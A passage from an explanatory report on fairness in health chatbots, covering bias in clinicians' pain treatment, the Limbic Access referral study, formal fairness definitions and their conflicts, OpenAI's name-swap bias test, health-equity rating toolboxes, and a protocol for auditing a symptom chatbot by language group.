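One woman interviewed, whose doctors had not always taken her symptoms seriously, hoped that AI might correct this, as long as its training didn't teach it the same bias. The philosophical literature mostly compares chatbots with an attentive therapist, but for someone whose doctor doesn't listen, a chatbot that takes every symptom at face value could be an improvement. The interviews can't show whether it would be, because they covered what people expected from such systems, not their experience of using one.

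Even if people do say more to a chatbot, others may not believe them. A man might tell a chatbot about his drinking because it feels private, then find that the doctor who decides on his treatment has read a summary of the conversation and now doubts everything else he says.

### Which claims can researchers test?

Few researchers have tried to test these claims. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reviewed 101 articles on the ethics of mental health chatbots and found that only 11 used empirical methods such as surveys or interviews.

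The claim that clinicians trust software over patients has some support outside chatbots. In a study that Pozzi and Santoni de Sio cite, clinicians said that when a new patient's prescription-monitoring profile looked worrying, they declined to prescribe except for acute conditions they could verify. An experiment could test this for chatbots by giving clinicians a patient's statement and a chatbot summary that contradicts it. Some clinicians would see the same summary under a colleague's name, which would show whether clinicians give the chatbot extra credibility. Varying the patient's social group would show whether some patients lose more credibility than others, which is what matters for Fricker's definition.

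Researchers could test whether people silence themselves by randomly assigning patients to describe their symptoms to a chatbot or a nurse, then comparing what they reveal with what they later say they left out. Participation is harder to measure, but researchers could check how often users challenge a chatbot's interpretation and whether it changes its reply sensibly. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes resistance to epistemic injustice one of three conditions for a trustworthy system, and says that users must count as legitimate knowers. Without measures like these, nobody could check a developer's claim to meet that condition.

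Kay and colleagues propose a test for amplified prejudice. Researchers would first ask members of a group which common stories discredit them, then write prompts that might lead a model to repeat those stories. Group members would also judge the answers, since outsiders might miss an insult or see one where the group does not. The test would also need a rule for disagreements within the group, because older and younger members, for example, may not find the same stories harmful.

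Mollema's prediction about disappearing concepts would take the longest to test. Researchers would have to record how people in a community explain parenthood or illness before chatbots become common there, and again years later. They would also have to compare that community with a similar one that uses chatbots less, because schools, television and migration can displace the same concepts.

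## Is an unequal chatbot still better than the care people have now?

An unequal chatbot is often better for people who would otherwise get no help, as long as its mistakes don't keep them from care they could have reached. The answer is less clear for people who already have a decent clinic, because few trials compare a chatbot with a good human service. Some evidence, mostly from one English study, suggests that a chatbot can narrow a gap between groups. But a chatbot can also widen the gap while helping everyone, and philosophers disagree about whether that is unjust.

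### The case for chatbots

Human care is scarcest in the poorest places. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* cites estimates that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries get minimally adequate treatment, and 8% in poorer countries. A chatbot costs little per conversation, is available at any hour and can answer in dozens of languages, though not equally well. In Kenya, human staff alone could not answer all the questions sent to PROMPTS, a service for pregnant women and new mothers. These grew from 100 a day to about 12,000 by February 2025, according to IDRC, a Canadian development agency that helped fund the service.

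Some people can't get to a clinic even if there is one nearby. Stanford University's *Evidence for AI-Enabled Women's Health Care* reports that around 70% of women in urban India say they can't leave home even once a day. Many delay care or go without it, especially for conditions they find embarrassing. A chatbot on a phone could help with both problems, at least for a woman whose phone nobody else reads.

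Waiting for a perfectly fair chatbot can therefore do harm. If a developer held back a health chatbot until it worked as well in Swahili as in English, Swahili speakers without a doctor might lose the only advice available to them. Supporters can also argue that human care is biased too, so a chatbot with some bias could still be an improvement.

### How fairly do clinicians treat pain?

Pain treatment is one of the best-documented examples of bias in human care. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) describes a US study of emergency patients with broken limbs in which 57% of Black patients received painkillers, compared with 74% of white patients, although they reported similar pain. In another study, physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients. Overprescribing to white patients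 may explain some of the difference in treatment. But among people with advanced cancer, only 35% of minority patients got the prescriptions that World Health Organization guidelines recommend, compared with 50% of other patients.

Hoffman and colleagues looked for a cause by giving 222 white medical students and residents two invented cases, one about a Black patient and one about a white patient. The trainees rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. They also judged 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people, 11 of them false. About half thought at least one false statement was possibly, probably or definitely true. Among second-year students, 42% thought Black people might have thicker skin than white people, as did 25% of residents.

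Trainees who believed more of these statements than average rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment for the Black patient. Those who believed fewer rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and showed no racial bias in their treatment recommendations.

Women also tend to get less pain relief in emergency departments. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (2024) analyzed records of 21,851 patients in two countries. Both male and female doctors prescribed painkillers to women less often than to men, even after the researchers adjusted for reported pain and many other factors. Young and Matthews cite another study of patients with similar pain scores, in which 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. In *Time to Analgesia Provision for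 Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department*, women with abdominal pain waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first dose. However, *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* notes that some emergency department studies have found no difference, or more pain relief for women.

The recent audits in which models rated pain almost equally look encouraging compared with these figures, but the models judged written cases, while most of the human figures describe real patients. As a group, Hoffman and colleagues' trainees didn't rate the Black patient's pain lower either, so a written test could miss a disparity that appears in hospitals. A model that passes such a test may be no fairer than a doctor at the bedside. And a chatbot can reduce this bias only if it influences the clinician's decision, because a patient with a broken arm still needs a clinician to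 prescribe morphine.

### A chatbot that increased referrals to therapy

The best evidence that a chatbot can narrow a gap comes from NHS Talking Therapies, a public service in England for people with anxiety or depression. People can refer themselves, and some local services have added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. According to *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, the chatbot collects contact details, asks about symptoms and attaches the answers to the patient's record, but a clinician still carries out the assessment.

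The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* describes a study of this chatbot that Habicht and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an ordinary online form, covering 129,400 patients. In the services with the chatbot, referrals rose from 30,690 in the three months before the launch to 36,070 in the three months after, an increase of 17.5%, although the published figure is 15%.

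| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Services without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | +17.5% | +6% |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Nonbinary | +179% | −5% |

*Change in referrals, from The Mental Elf's account of Habicht and colleagues. The first figure is calculated from the counts.*

Waiting times did not change significantly. In comments that patients left afterward, gender-minority patients were more likely than others to mention the absence of a human. Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to write that they had realized they needed treatment. These comments averaged 51 characters, so they are weak evidence of why referrals rose. But bisexual and gender-minority patients interviewed for *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* also preferred to refer themselves, because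 it felt anonymous and they avoided being judged.

The study was not randomized, so the services that adopted the chatbot may have differed in other ways, such as how much they advertised. The estimated increase is least precise for nonbinary people. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, gives an odds ratio of 2.95 compared with services without the chatbot, but the true figure could plausibly be from 2.1 to 4.2. Their review of 13 studies of Limbic Access and a similar tool found no reports of harm, but also no evidence on the quality or accuracy of the information the tools collect. Companies supplied much of the evidence, and the *Committee discussion* from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, notes that most of the published studies' authors had ties to the companies.

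A referral also doesn't guarantee treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that in south London, most ethnic minority groups were less likely than white British people to be assessed after a referral, and less likely to start treatment after an assessment. If those gaps remain, some people the chatbot brings in will still go without therapy. The chatbot narrowed a gap in who asks for help, but the chatbot study doesn't show that it narrowed the gap in who recovers.

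In July 2025 NICE allowed services to use both tools while they collect more evidence (*Resource impact summary report*, 2025). Its committee thought the tools could exclude people who have no smartphone or whose first language isn't English. People experiencing domestic violence might also avoid them for fear that someone would see their answers. The committee concluded that these groups were unlikely to lose out if services kept other ways to refer people, such as by phone.

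### Trials in disadvantaged communities

In Hong Kong, a chatbot increased flu vaccination among people from Pakistan, India and Nepal. In *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned groups of participants to get the chatbot immediately or later. Three months after the program ended, 68% of those who had used the chatbot had received a flu vaccine, compared with 2% of those still waiting. For COVID-19 vaccines, the figures were 2.3% and 0.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

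This was a simple scripted chatbot, not a language model. It also helped people find a vaccination center and book an appointment, and let them contact trained research assistants, who received 18 questions, all from women. The trial shows that the whole package worked much better than no program, but not how much the chatbot contributed or whether a community nurse would have done as well. It also had no comparison group from the Chinese majority, so it doesn't show whether the gap between groups narrowed.

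In *Chatbot-based health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, Klapow, Zinser and colleagues (2026) followed 1,293 caregivers in Jamaica, Malaysia and the Philippines who signed up for a five-week chatbot program for parents. Half stopped within about two days, and 93.8% completed less than a quarter of the content. One parent in the Philippines couldn't reply while cooking, and the chatbot didn't recognize the later reply. Another had to copy the chatbot's exact words. Klapow and colleagues argue that sign-ups overstate access, and that evaluators should look at "effective access", meaning whether people stay long enough to get more than token help. Many of these problems came from a rigid script, and a language model would probably handle late or misspelled replies better, but it wouldn't give parents more free time.

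A trial in Kenya gave the AI to clinicians instead of patients. The tool read their notes during visits to 16 clinics and flagged possible mistakes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. According to the medical information company epocrates, which gives a total of 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those with the tool and 2.0% of those without it. With so few failures in either group, the tool had little room to improve outcomes. Better advice may still matter more for long-term illnesses, but this result is a reason not to assume that better advice makes people healthier.

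### Better than what?

How good a chatbot looks depends on the alternative. For someone with chest pain at night and no clinic within reach, the alternative is no care. Even then, a bad answer can be worse than none if it persuades the person to stay at home the next morning. In the study of ChatGPT users in four countries, more than a fifth of the health conversations were high-risk. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also cite a warning that fluent but unreliable advice could widen health disparities in poorer countries.

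"Better than nothing" is also a weak defense for those responsible for the lack of care. A government that has closed a town's clinic can't justify a poor chatbot by pointing out that the town has no clinic. The defense doesn't excuse faults that the developer could easily fix, either. A free clinic that always saw men first would be better for women than no clinic, but women could still reasonably complain about being seen after men.

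When a hospital replaces staff with a chatbot, the right comparison is with the care its patients get now, including long waits and bias. The chatbot would look too harmful compared with an ideal doctor and too good compared with no care at all.

A health ministry or charity should also ask what else the money could buy. The outside group that assessed the evidence for NICE calculated that, even if the referral chatbots saved no staff time, they would be worth their license fees if each referral gained the patient 0.0003 of a year in full health, or about two and a half hours. NICE values that gain at £6. This would buy very little human therapy, so a chatbot this cheap doesn't have to do much to be worthwhile. But the calculation leaves out training and safety checks, which can be expensive.

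*What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* (2026) describes how the charity GiveDirectly offered a ChatGPT-powered chatbot to 832 people in rural Rwanda who were also receiving about $1,000 in cash. They asked it about spending plans, business and family conflicts. This first phase tested only whether people would use the chatbot. GiveDirectly plans to compare cash alone with cash plus a chatbot later, which would show what the chatbot adds. To find out whether the chatbot is a better use of the money than more cash, the cash-only group would need to receive the chatbot's cost as extra cash.

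### When everyone gains but the gap grows

A useful chatbot can widen a gap because some people can do more with it than others. *The ethics of using virtual assistants to help people in vulnerable positions* (Kraaijeveld, van Heijster and colleagues, 2025) reports on Dutch focus groups with 23 people who receive care and 13 caregivers. The groups discussed a proposed chatbot for requesting care, which people with cognitive impairments were helping to develop. One participant said that "formulating your request for help, is a request for help in itself". Another had aphasia, a language disorder, and would not have been able to write a clear question. Kraaijeveld and colleagues conclude that some people may benefit much less than others even when a chatbot's intended users help design it.

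When an intervention helps some groups more than others, researchers call the resulting gaps "intervention-generated inequalities". The term appears in *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI exercise coach. The volunteers had higher incomes and more education than the general population, so the results don't show whether the coach would help poorer people as much.

Suppose two equally large groups have a chronic illness. A city can afford either a chatbot for everyone or, for the worse-off group only, a simpler chatbot and human helpers who call people and book appointments.

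| Option | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Chatbot for everyone | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Chatbot with helpers for the worse-off group | 20 | 15 | 5 |

*Average days without symptoms each month.*

An egalitarian, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, would object that giving everyone the chatbot widens the gap. Most egalitarians also care about people's health, so they could still prefer this to no program. Rejecting the chatbot just to keep the gap at 10 days would be levelling down, because it would leave both groups sicker than necessary. But egalitarians would clearly prefer the chatbot with helpers.

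A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off but doesn't object to the gap itself. The chatbot for everyone is better than no program because both groups gain. Whether the option with helpers is even better depends on the weight. If a healthy day counts twice as much for the worse-off group, the chatbot for everyone scores 5 + (2 × 2) = 9, and the option with helpers scores 5 × 2 = 10. The chatbot for everyone scores higher if the weight is below about 1.7.

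A sufficientarian asks whether each person has enough. If enough means 15 good days a month, the chatbot for everyone leaves the worse-off group three days short, while the helpers bring that group up to 15. The better-off group's extra days count for little, because that group already had enough. But if enough means 12 days, the chatbot for everyone achieves that too, and a sufficientarian has no objection to the wider gap.

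So only someone who cared about nothing but equality would prefer having no program to giving everyone the chatbot. It is harder to say whether the city may choose the chatbot when it could afford the helpers. That depends on how much extra weight the worst off should get, or on how much care is enough.

The example also assumes that one group's gain doesn't harm the other. This is usually true of health, since one person's recovery doesn't make anyone else sicker, but it is often false of jobs and housing. If a chatbot greatly improves the applications of people who write well and slightly improves everyone else's, the second group may get fewer apartments than before, even though their applications are better. That loss would count against the chatbot under all three views.

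### Two tiers of care

A cheap substitute could also weaken poor people's claim to a human clinician. Once a district has a health chatbot, officials can say everyone there has access to care, and they may feel less pressure to hire a nurse. Richer patients would keep their doctors and use chatbots as well. Some people Townsend and colleagues interviewed in the UK feared that medical AI would lower standards of care. Relational egalitarians would object to this two-tier arrangement even if poorer patients became healthier, because it treats them as people whose problems don't merit a human's time. Pozzi and De Proost similarly object that a shortage of therapists doesn't justify new epistemic injustices.

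One reply is that there are already two tiers, and the lower one is often no care at all. A chatbot can also lead people to human care, as the referral chatbot in England seems to have done, but we don't yet know whether this happens elsewhere. *AI-Supported Sexual and Reproductive Health Information and Care-Seeking among Women in India* (Jalota and Moshfegh, 2026), a registered randomized trial in low-income communities in Mumbai, will test whether a chatbot changes women's use of formal and informal care. The trial won't show whether governments hire fewer clinicians once a chatbot is in place. Finding that out would take years of staffing records from places with and without one.

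The same tool can add to human care in one clinic and replace it in another. In one study, Limbic Access shortened assessments by 12.7 minutes. Clinical experts told NICE that staff would use the saved time for better conversations with patients, but a manager short of money could cut jobs instead.

People differ on whether a human is the better option. Some of the English patients liked the chatbot because no human was involved, while several Dutch participants wanted to see a person. A chatbot seems most like second-class care when its users can't reach a person if they want one. One mother who used PROMPTS in Kenya said she realized the service was real only when somebody called her.

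## What would a fairness analysis of a chatbot have to measure?

A fairness analysis would have to measure how often a chatbot's answers harm each group in real use, and whether the chatbot answers people differently because of their identity. Formal definitions of fairness help with some of this, but they suit decisions such as approving a loan better than open conversation, and some conflict with each other. The analyst also has to decide which differences between answers are justified, since giving everyone the same answer can be unfair.

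### Why measures for yes-or-no decisions fit conversation badly

Researchers developed most fairness measures for systems that make one decision about each person. For example, a bank's program approves or refuses a loan, and the bank later finds out which borrowers repaid. An analyst can then count the mistakes in each group and compare them.

A chatbot's answers are much harder to score. Advice about a swollen leg can be accurate but leave out the most important warning, or put it near the end of a long answer. Usually nobody finds out whether the advice was right, and the developer may not know which groups the user belongs to. Users also choose their own questions, so one group may get worse answers simply because it asks harder questions. And because each reply influences what the user writes next, a small early difference can grow during the conversation.

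The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. A test of how fairly a model ranks applicants can't show whether it writes weaker résumés for women.

### Group, individual and counterfactual fairness

Suppose a user writes that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight, and asks whether it can wait until Monday. This could be a blood clot, which needs treatment the same day. To apply the standard fairness definitions, an analyst has to reduce the chatbot's reply to whether it tells the user to get care today. Let R = 1 if it does and R = 0 if it doesn't. Let N = 1 if the user needs care today and N = 0 if not, and let G be the user's group.

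Group fairness compares averages between groups. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, describe three common versions:

- Demographic parity requires the chatbot to send the same share of each group to urgent care: P(R = 1 | G = a) = P(R = 1 | G = b).
- Equalized odds requires it to be right equally often about people who need care and equally often about people who don't: P(R = 1 | N = n, G = a) = P(R = 1 | N = n, G = b), for both n = 1 and n = 0.
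- Calibration, in its simplest form, requires its advice to go to be equally reliable for each group: P(N = 1 | R = 1, G = a) = P(N = 1 | R = 1, G = b).

An analyst can't check any of these from one exchange. It takes many similar exchanges, and someone has to establish which users needed care.

Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar answers. In symbols, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y), where d is the distance between the situations of users x and y, D is the distance between the chatbot's answers M(x) and M(y), and L is a fixed limit. A user with the same symptoms whose flight was a day earlier should get nearly the same advice. Similarity is hard to measure, though. If another user adds that she takes the contraceptive pill, her message differs by only a few words, but her risk of a clot is higher. If someone sends the original message in Nigerian Pidgin, most of the words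 may change while the medical situation stays the same.

Counterfactual fairness requires the chatbot to give a user the same answer it would have given if they had belonged to another group. Because chatbots answer with some randomness, the condition applies to the probability of each reply r: P(R(a) = r | x, G = a) = P(R(b) = r | x, G = a). Here x is what the analyst knows about the user, and R(b) is the reply the same user would have received as a member of group b.

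Audits approximate this by changing a name or label, but belonging to another group would change much more. If the woman on the pill had been a man, he would not have been taking it, and he might have described the pain differently or asked sooner. Anthis and colleagues argue that such causes are often difficult to work out for even one task. Xue and colleagues treat the simpler test, changing one characteristic and observing the response, as a separate definition called causal fairness.

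### Why the group measures conflict

A chatbot can't satisfy all the common group fairness measures when one group needs urgent care more often than another. Anthis and colleagues cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) for this result, and an invented example shows why. In each of two groups, 1,000 people ask about a swollen calf. The chatbot sends 80% of the people who need care today, and 10% of those who don't, for urgent care. These rates are the same in both groups, so the chatbot satisfies equalized odds.

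| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who need care today | 300 | 100 |
| People the chatbot rightly sends | 240 | 80 |
| People the chatbot sends unnecessarily | 70 | 90 |
| Share of the whole group that it sends | 31% | 17% |
| Share of those it sends who needed to go | 77% | 47% |

The last two rows show that the chatbot fails both demographic parity and calibration. The general reason is easy to see in a formula. If p is the share of a group that needs care, t is the share of those people whom the chatbot sends, and f is the share of everyone else whom it sends, then

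share of those sent who needed to go = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Even if t and f are the same for both groups, the result is higher for the group with the higher p. For any useful chatbot, the result would be the same for both groups only if they had the same p or the chatbot never sent anyone unnecessarily.

The measures are still useful, because each one tracks a different harm. An untreated clot can kill, while an unnecessary trip may waste only an afternoon, so equal rates of missed emergencies probably matter most here. Unnecessary trips would matter more if group B had to pay $1,000 for each one. None of the measures can show whether the difference in need is itself unjust, as it might be if people in group A do jobs that damage their health.

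### Can a general-purpose model be fair at all?

Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose language model can satisfy these definitions across everything people use it for. A bank can remove gender from the data its lending program uses, although other facts may still reveal it. Nobody can do the same for a language model, because its training text mentions gender, nationality and other traits almost everywhere. The researchers give the example of a sentence about Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. The sentence no longer makes sense without the word "Portugal".

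Different uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant, so removing gender information from a model for lending would make it worse for medicine. A model that is fair to one population may also be unfair to another with different needs.

Two fair systems can produce unfair results when they work together. Suppose a chatbot summarizes everybody's symptoms equally well, and a booking program reads only the first 200 words of each summary. Older patients with several illnesses need longer summaries, so the program would miss more of their symptoms.

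These are good reasons to distrust a general claim that a model is "fair", but they don't rule out a particular chatbot being fair enough for a particular use. No doctor could satisfy every formal definition of fairness for every possible population either, yet a hospital can compare how often its doctors miss clots in women and in men. Anthis and colleagues recommend testing models in specific contexts. They also acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions might avoid the problem.

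### OpenAI's test of first-person fairness

Eloundou and colleagues describe their study as the first large-scale fairness evaluation based on real chats. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of a user's chats. The researchers could therefore replay a real request as if someone with a different name had sent it. They did this in four steps:

1. A model sorted about 11.4 million real English prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, debugging code and giving medical advice. About 30% of the prompts fitted one of these tasks. The researchers kept up to 20,000 prompts per task, plus a random sample of 100,000 to represent ordinary use.
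2. OpenAI's models answered the prompts for users with different first names. Thirty names signaled gender, and another 320 signaled both gender and race.
3. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers without seeing which name had received which. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. It did the same for race.
4. The researchers took the share of pairs that matched a stereotype and subtracted the share that reversed it.

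The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. One real prompt asked for simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT chooses each meaning half the time for everyone. In 25% of pairs the woman gets education and the man gets engineering, and in another 25% the reverse happens, so the net rate is zero. If ChatGPT instead chooses education for 60% of women and 40% of men, the two shares are 36% and 16%, and the net rate is 20%.

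Hiding the names from GPT-4o also mattered. When the researchers told it which group had received each answer, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the groups.

In ordinary chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for the five newer models. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on these tasks, but the newer models averaged below 1% on every task. GPT-4o's evaluations showed no significant differences in answer quality, including accuracy and clarity, by gender or race. Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, except in travel, where a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name.

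The test also helped to show where in the system bias increases or decreases. On a selection of tasks, gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning, a late stage of tuning that rewards preferred answers, as after it. With GPT-4o mini, these stereotypes were about twice as common when the name came from the chatbot's memory as when it came from the user's written profile.

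To check GPT-4o's judgments, the researchers had people recruited online rate a sample of answer pairs from public chats:

| What GPT-4o judged | Correlation with people's average ratings |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
| Stereotypes about Asian users | 0.75 |
| Stereotypes about Black users | 0.67 |
| Stereotypes about Hispanic users | 0.34 |
| Which answer uses more technical terms | 0.67 |
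| Which answer uses simpler language | 0.48 |

*A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none (Eloundou and colleagues).*

The low rate of gender stereotypes is therefore more trustworthy than the low racial rates. Models from other companies were generally no better as judges, although the largest Llama 3.1 model reached 0.69 for stereotypes about Hispanic users. The result for simple language also matters, because GPT-4o rated the answers given to users with female names as simpler slightly more often, in 52.1% of pairs. People might not notice that difference or agree that it exists.

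This is a strong method for detecting stereotypes that a name triggers, but it misses most of the other problems audits have found. It covers only English, two genders and four racial groups. It uses only the first message of each chat, because the user's later messages depend on the chatbot's original replies. It changes the name but not the writing style or topic, so it can't detect whether people who write in a dialect or ask about different things get worse answers. It would also give a perfect score to a chatbot that gave everyone the same dangerous advice.

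An average over tasks can also hide a problem in one of them. If stories made up 5% of chats and had a net rate of 2%, while every other task had a rate of zero, the overall rate would be 0.1%. Eloundou and colleagues partly avoid this by reporting tasks separately, but about 70% of the prompts did not fit any of the 66 tasks.

OpenAI now uses a narrower version of the test in its system cards, its published reports on testing new models. The card for GPT-5.5 describes more than 600 prompts in which the user begins with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley" and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o is still the judge. OpenAI chose prompts that it considers about ten times as difficult as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten. The scores were 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI treats these as roughly equal.

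A score of 0.0112 means an estimated net rate of about 1.1% in ordinary use. This figure can't be compared with the rate in the 2024 study, which was about a tenth as high, because the prompts, the way of giving the name and the calculation all differ. OpenAI describes the same test in the card for GPT-5.6 but gives the scores only in a chart. The bias sections of both cards compare only male and female names, so they can't show whether stereotypes about race have become more or less common.

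### A toolbox for judging health answers

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, offer a way to find problems that name swaps miss. The team, mostly from Google, worked with health equity experts and physicians to define six kinds of bias in answers to medical questions:

| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate for some groups | Stating that young people are not at risk of joint problems |
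| Leaves out some groups' experiences | Discussing incontinence only in women who have given birth |
| Stereotypes | Describing a patient with a stock phrase about their group |
| Omits social causes | Mentioning that a group's cancers are diagnosed late, but not its poor access to tests |
| Accepts a biased premise | Answering a question about heart disease without rejecting the stereotype in it |
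| Withholds information or resources | Giving one group worse information about malaria symptoms |

Raters can use these categories to judge a single answer, to compare two answers to the same question, or to compare answers to two questions that differ only in the person's identity or circumstances. Judging single answers is especially useful for detecting unequal impact. If a chatbot tells everybody that only older people get joint disease, comparing its answers to different users would not reveal the problem, but a rater could see that the answer is wrong for young people.

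The toolbox also includes seven sets of questions, 4,619 in all, that the team designed to provoke biased answers. One set focuses on health disparities in the United States and another on tropical diseases. Pfohl and colleagues collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of Google's Med-PaLM 2. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of its answers to these questions, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health searches. The higher figure shows that the questions can provoke biased answers, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would get one.

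The results depended on who rated the answers. On a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of answers and health equity experts in 22.0%, but the two groups reported similar rates on the seven provocative sets. An analysis should therefore report each group's ratings separately, since an average would hide disagreement about what bias is.

Med-PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the categories still apply to newer models, and later tests have used similar methods. Young and Matthews describe FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 paired medical questions. The accuracy of 12 models on these questions differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. Young and Matthews also mention a palliative care test in which experts found bias in a third of GPT-4o's answers to provocative questions.

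### When should answers differ?

An answer should differ when a fact about the user changes which answer is correct or useful. For example, isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so a chatbot should warn anyone who could become pregnant. Sex is only a rough guide to who needs this warning, because some transgender men need it and a woman who has had a hysterectomy does not.

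The same reasoning applies to law. Tenants in Lyon and Chicago should get different answers about their deposits, but two tenants in Lyon should get the same answer whether their names sound French or Algerian. Sometimes the law distinguishes between people, for instance when immigration status determines who can claim a benefit. The chatbot should then explain the rule accurately, even if it is unfair.

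A chatbot may adjust its wording to a user's reading level, but the content should stay the same. Someone who asks for simple language about a new medicine needs the same information about the dose, the warnings and when to call a doctor as anyone else. An analyst can test this by listing the essential facts in advance and counting how many appear in each version of the answer. Simplifying an answer only because the user has a female name would also be unfair.

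*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. A model can do well on such tests and still make mistakes about real differences. Claude, for example, responded that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups. In one, a US clothing store has a no-headwear rule, and the model must choose which headgear the store could refuse to let a job applicant wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap rather than a hijab, because employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice.

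They use two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness asks how often the model was right to make a distinction when it made one:

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was justified)

Suppose there are 1,000 questions of each kind. A model that makes 700 correct distinctions and 300 unjustified ones scores 0.70 on both measures. A model that always distinguishes between groups might make 900 correct distinctions and 1,000 unjustified ones, which would score 0.90 for difference awareness but only 0.47 for contextual awareness. Reporting only difference awareness would therefore reward stereotyping.

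Some of the questions have factual answers, but others depend on values. One of the latter asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would reject the official answer, so the score partly measures whether a model agrees with the researchers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people choose the question sets that suit their purpose.

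Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, think models often recognize relevant differences but default to the easier rule of treating everyone alike. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a situation justified a distinction before answering the question. On the four value-based question sets, this method produced the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, though that count doesn't include contextual awareness. Giving models the correct first decision did not always improve their final answers and sometimes made them worse, so defaulting to an easier rule can't be the only problem.

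The right behavior is hardest to define when a chatbot knows the user's group but not the fact that matters. Sickle cell disease is more common among people with African ancestry, so ancestry is some evidence about the cause of unexplained pain. But doctors also once thought they had good evidence for adjusting kidney test results by race. The chatbot can often avoid the problem by asking about family history or by mentioning sickle cell disease to everyone who reports such pain. Where neither is practical, people disagree about how strong the statistics must be before the chatbot uses them, so an analyst should choose a rule before seeing the results.

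### A protocol for testing a chatbot

Suppose a regional health service wants to know whether its symptom chatbot is as safe for people who learned English as a second language as it is for native speakers. It could proceed in this order:

1. **Name the groups and the harm.** The service decides to count conversations that contain unsafe advice, including refusals that leave someone without urgent help. It asks people from both groups which harms it has overlooked. It also writes down which differences would be justified, such as simpler wording.
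2. **Sample real use.** It draws conversations from its own records, with consent and without personal details. It asks users about their first language, because guessing from names would put many people in the wrong group. A group that accounts for 1% of conversations would supply only about 100 of a random sample of 10,000, so the service samples small groups more heavily.
3. **Vary several cues.** It resends some of the questions with different names, stated backgrounds and styles of English, and compares the changes with the noise floor. This helps to show how much of any gap comes from unequal treatment and how much from what people ask.
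4. **Set a tolerated difference in advance.** The service decides that a gap of three percentage points would be too large. It also sets a maximum rate of unsafe conversations for every group, because a chatbot that endangers 40% of everyone has no gap at all.
5. **Judge whole conversations in context.** Clinicians read each conversation along with any relevant facts about the user, such as their illnesses and medicines. They don't see the user's group unless it is medically relevant, since it could influence their ratings. If a model does some of the judging, clinicians check its accuracy for each group separately.
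6. **Follow outcomes.** A week later, the service asks users whether they sought care and what happened. People who came to harm may be less likely to reply, so it also checks medical records where users have agreed to this. To find out what the chatbot caused, it would need to compare users with people randomly assigned to the ordinary phone line.
7. **Report by subgroup and model version.** It publishes the number of conversations and the margin of error for each group, including overlapping groups such as older women who speak Urdu. It repeats the test whenever the model, its instructions or its settings change.

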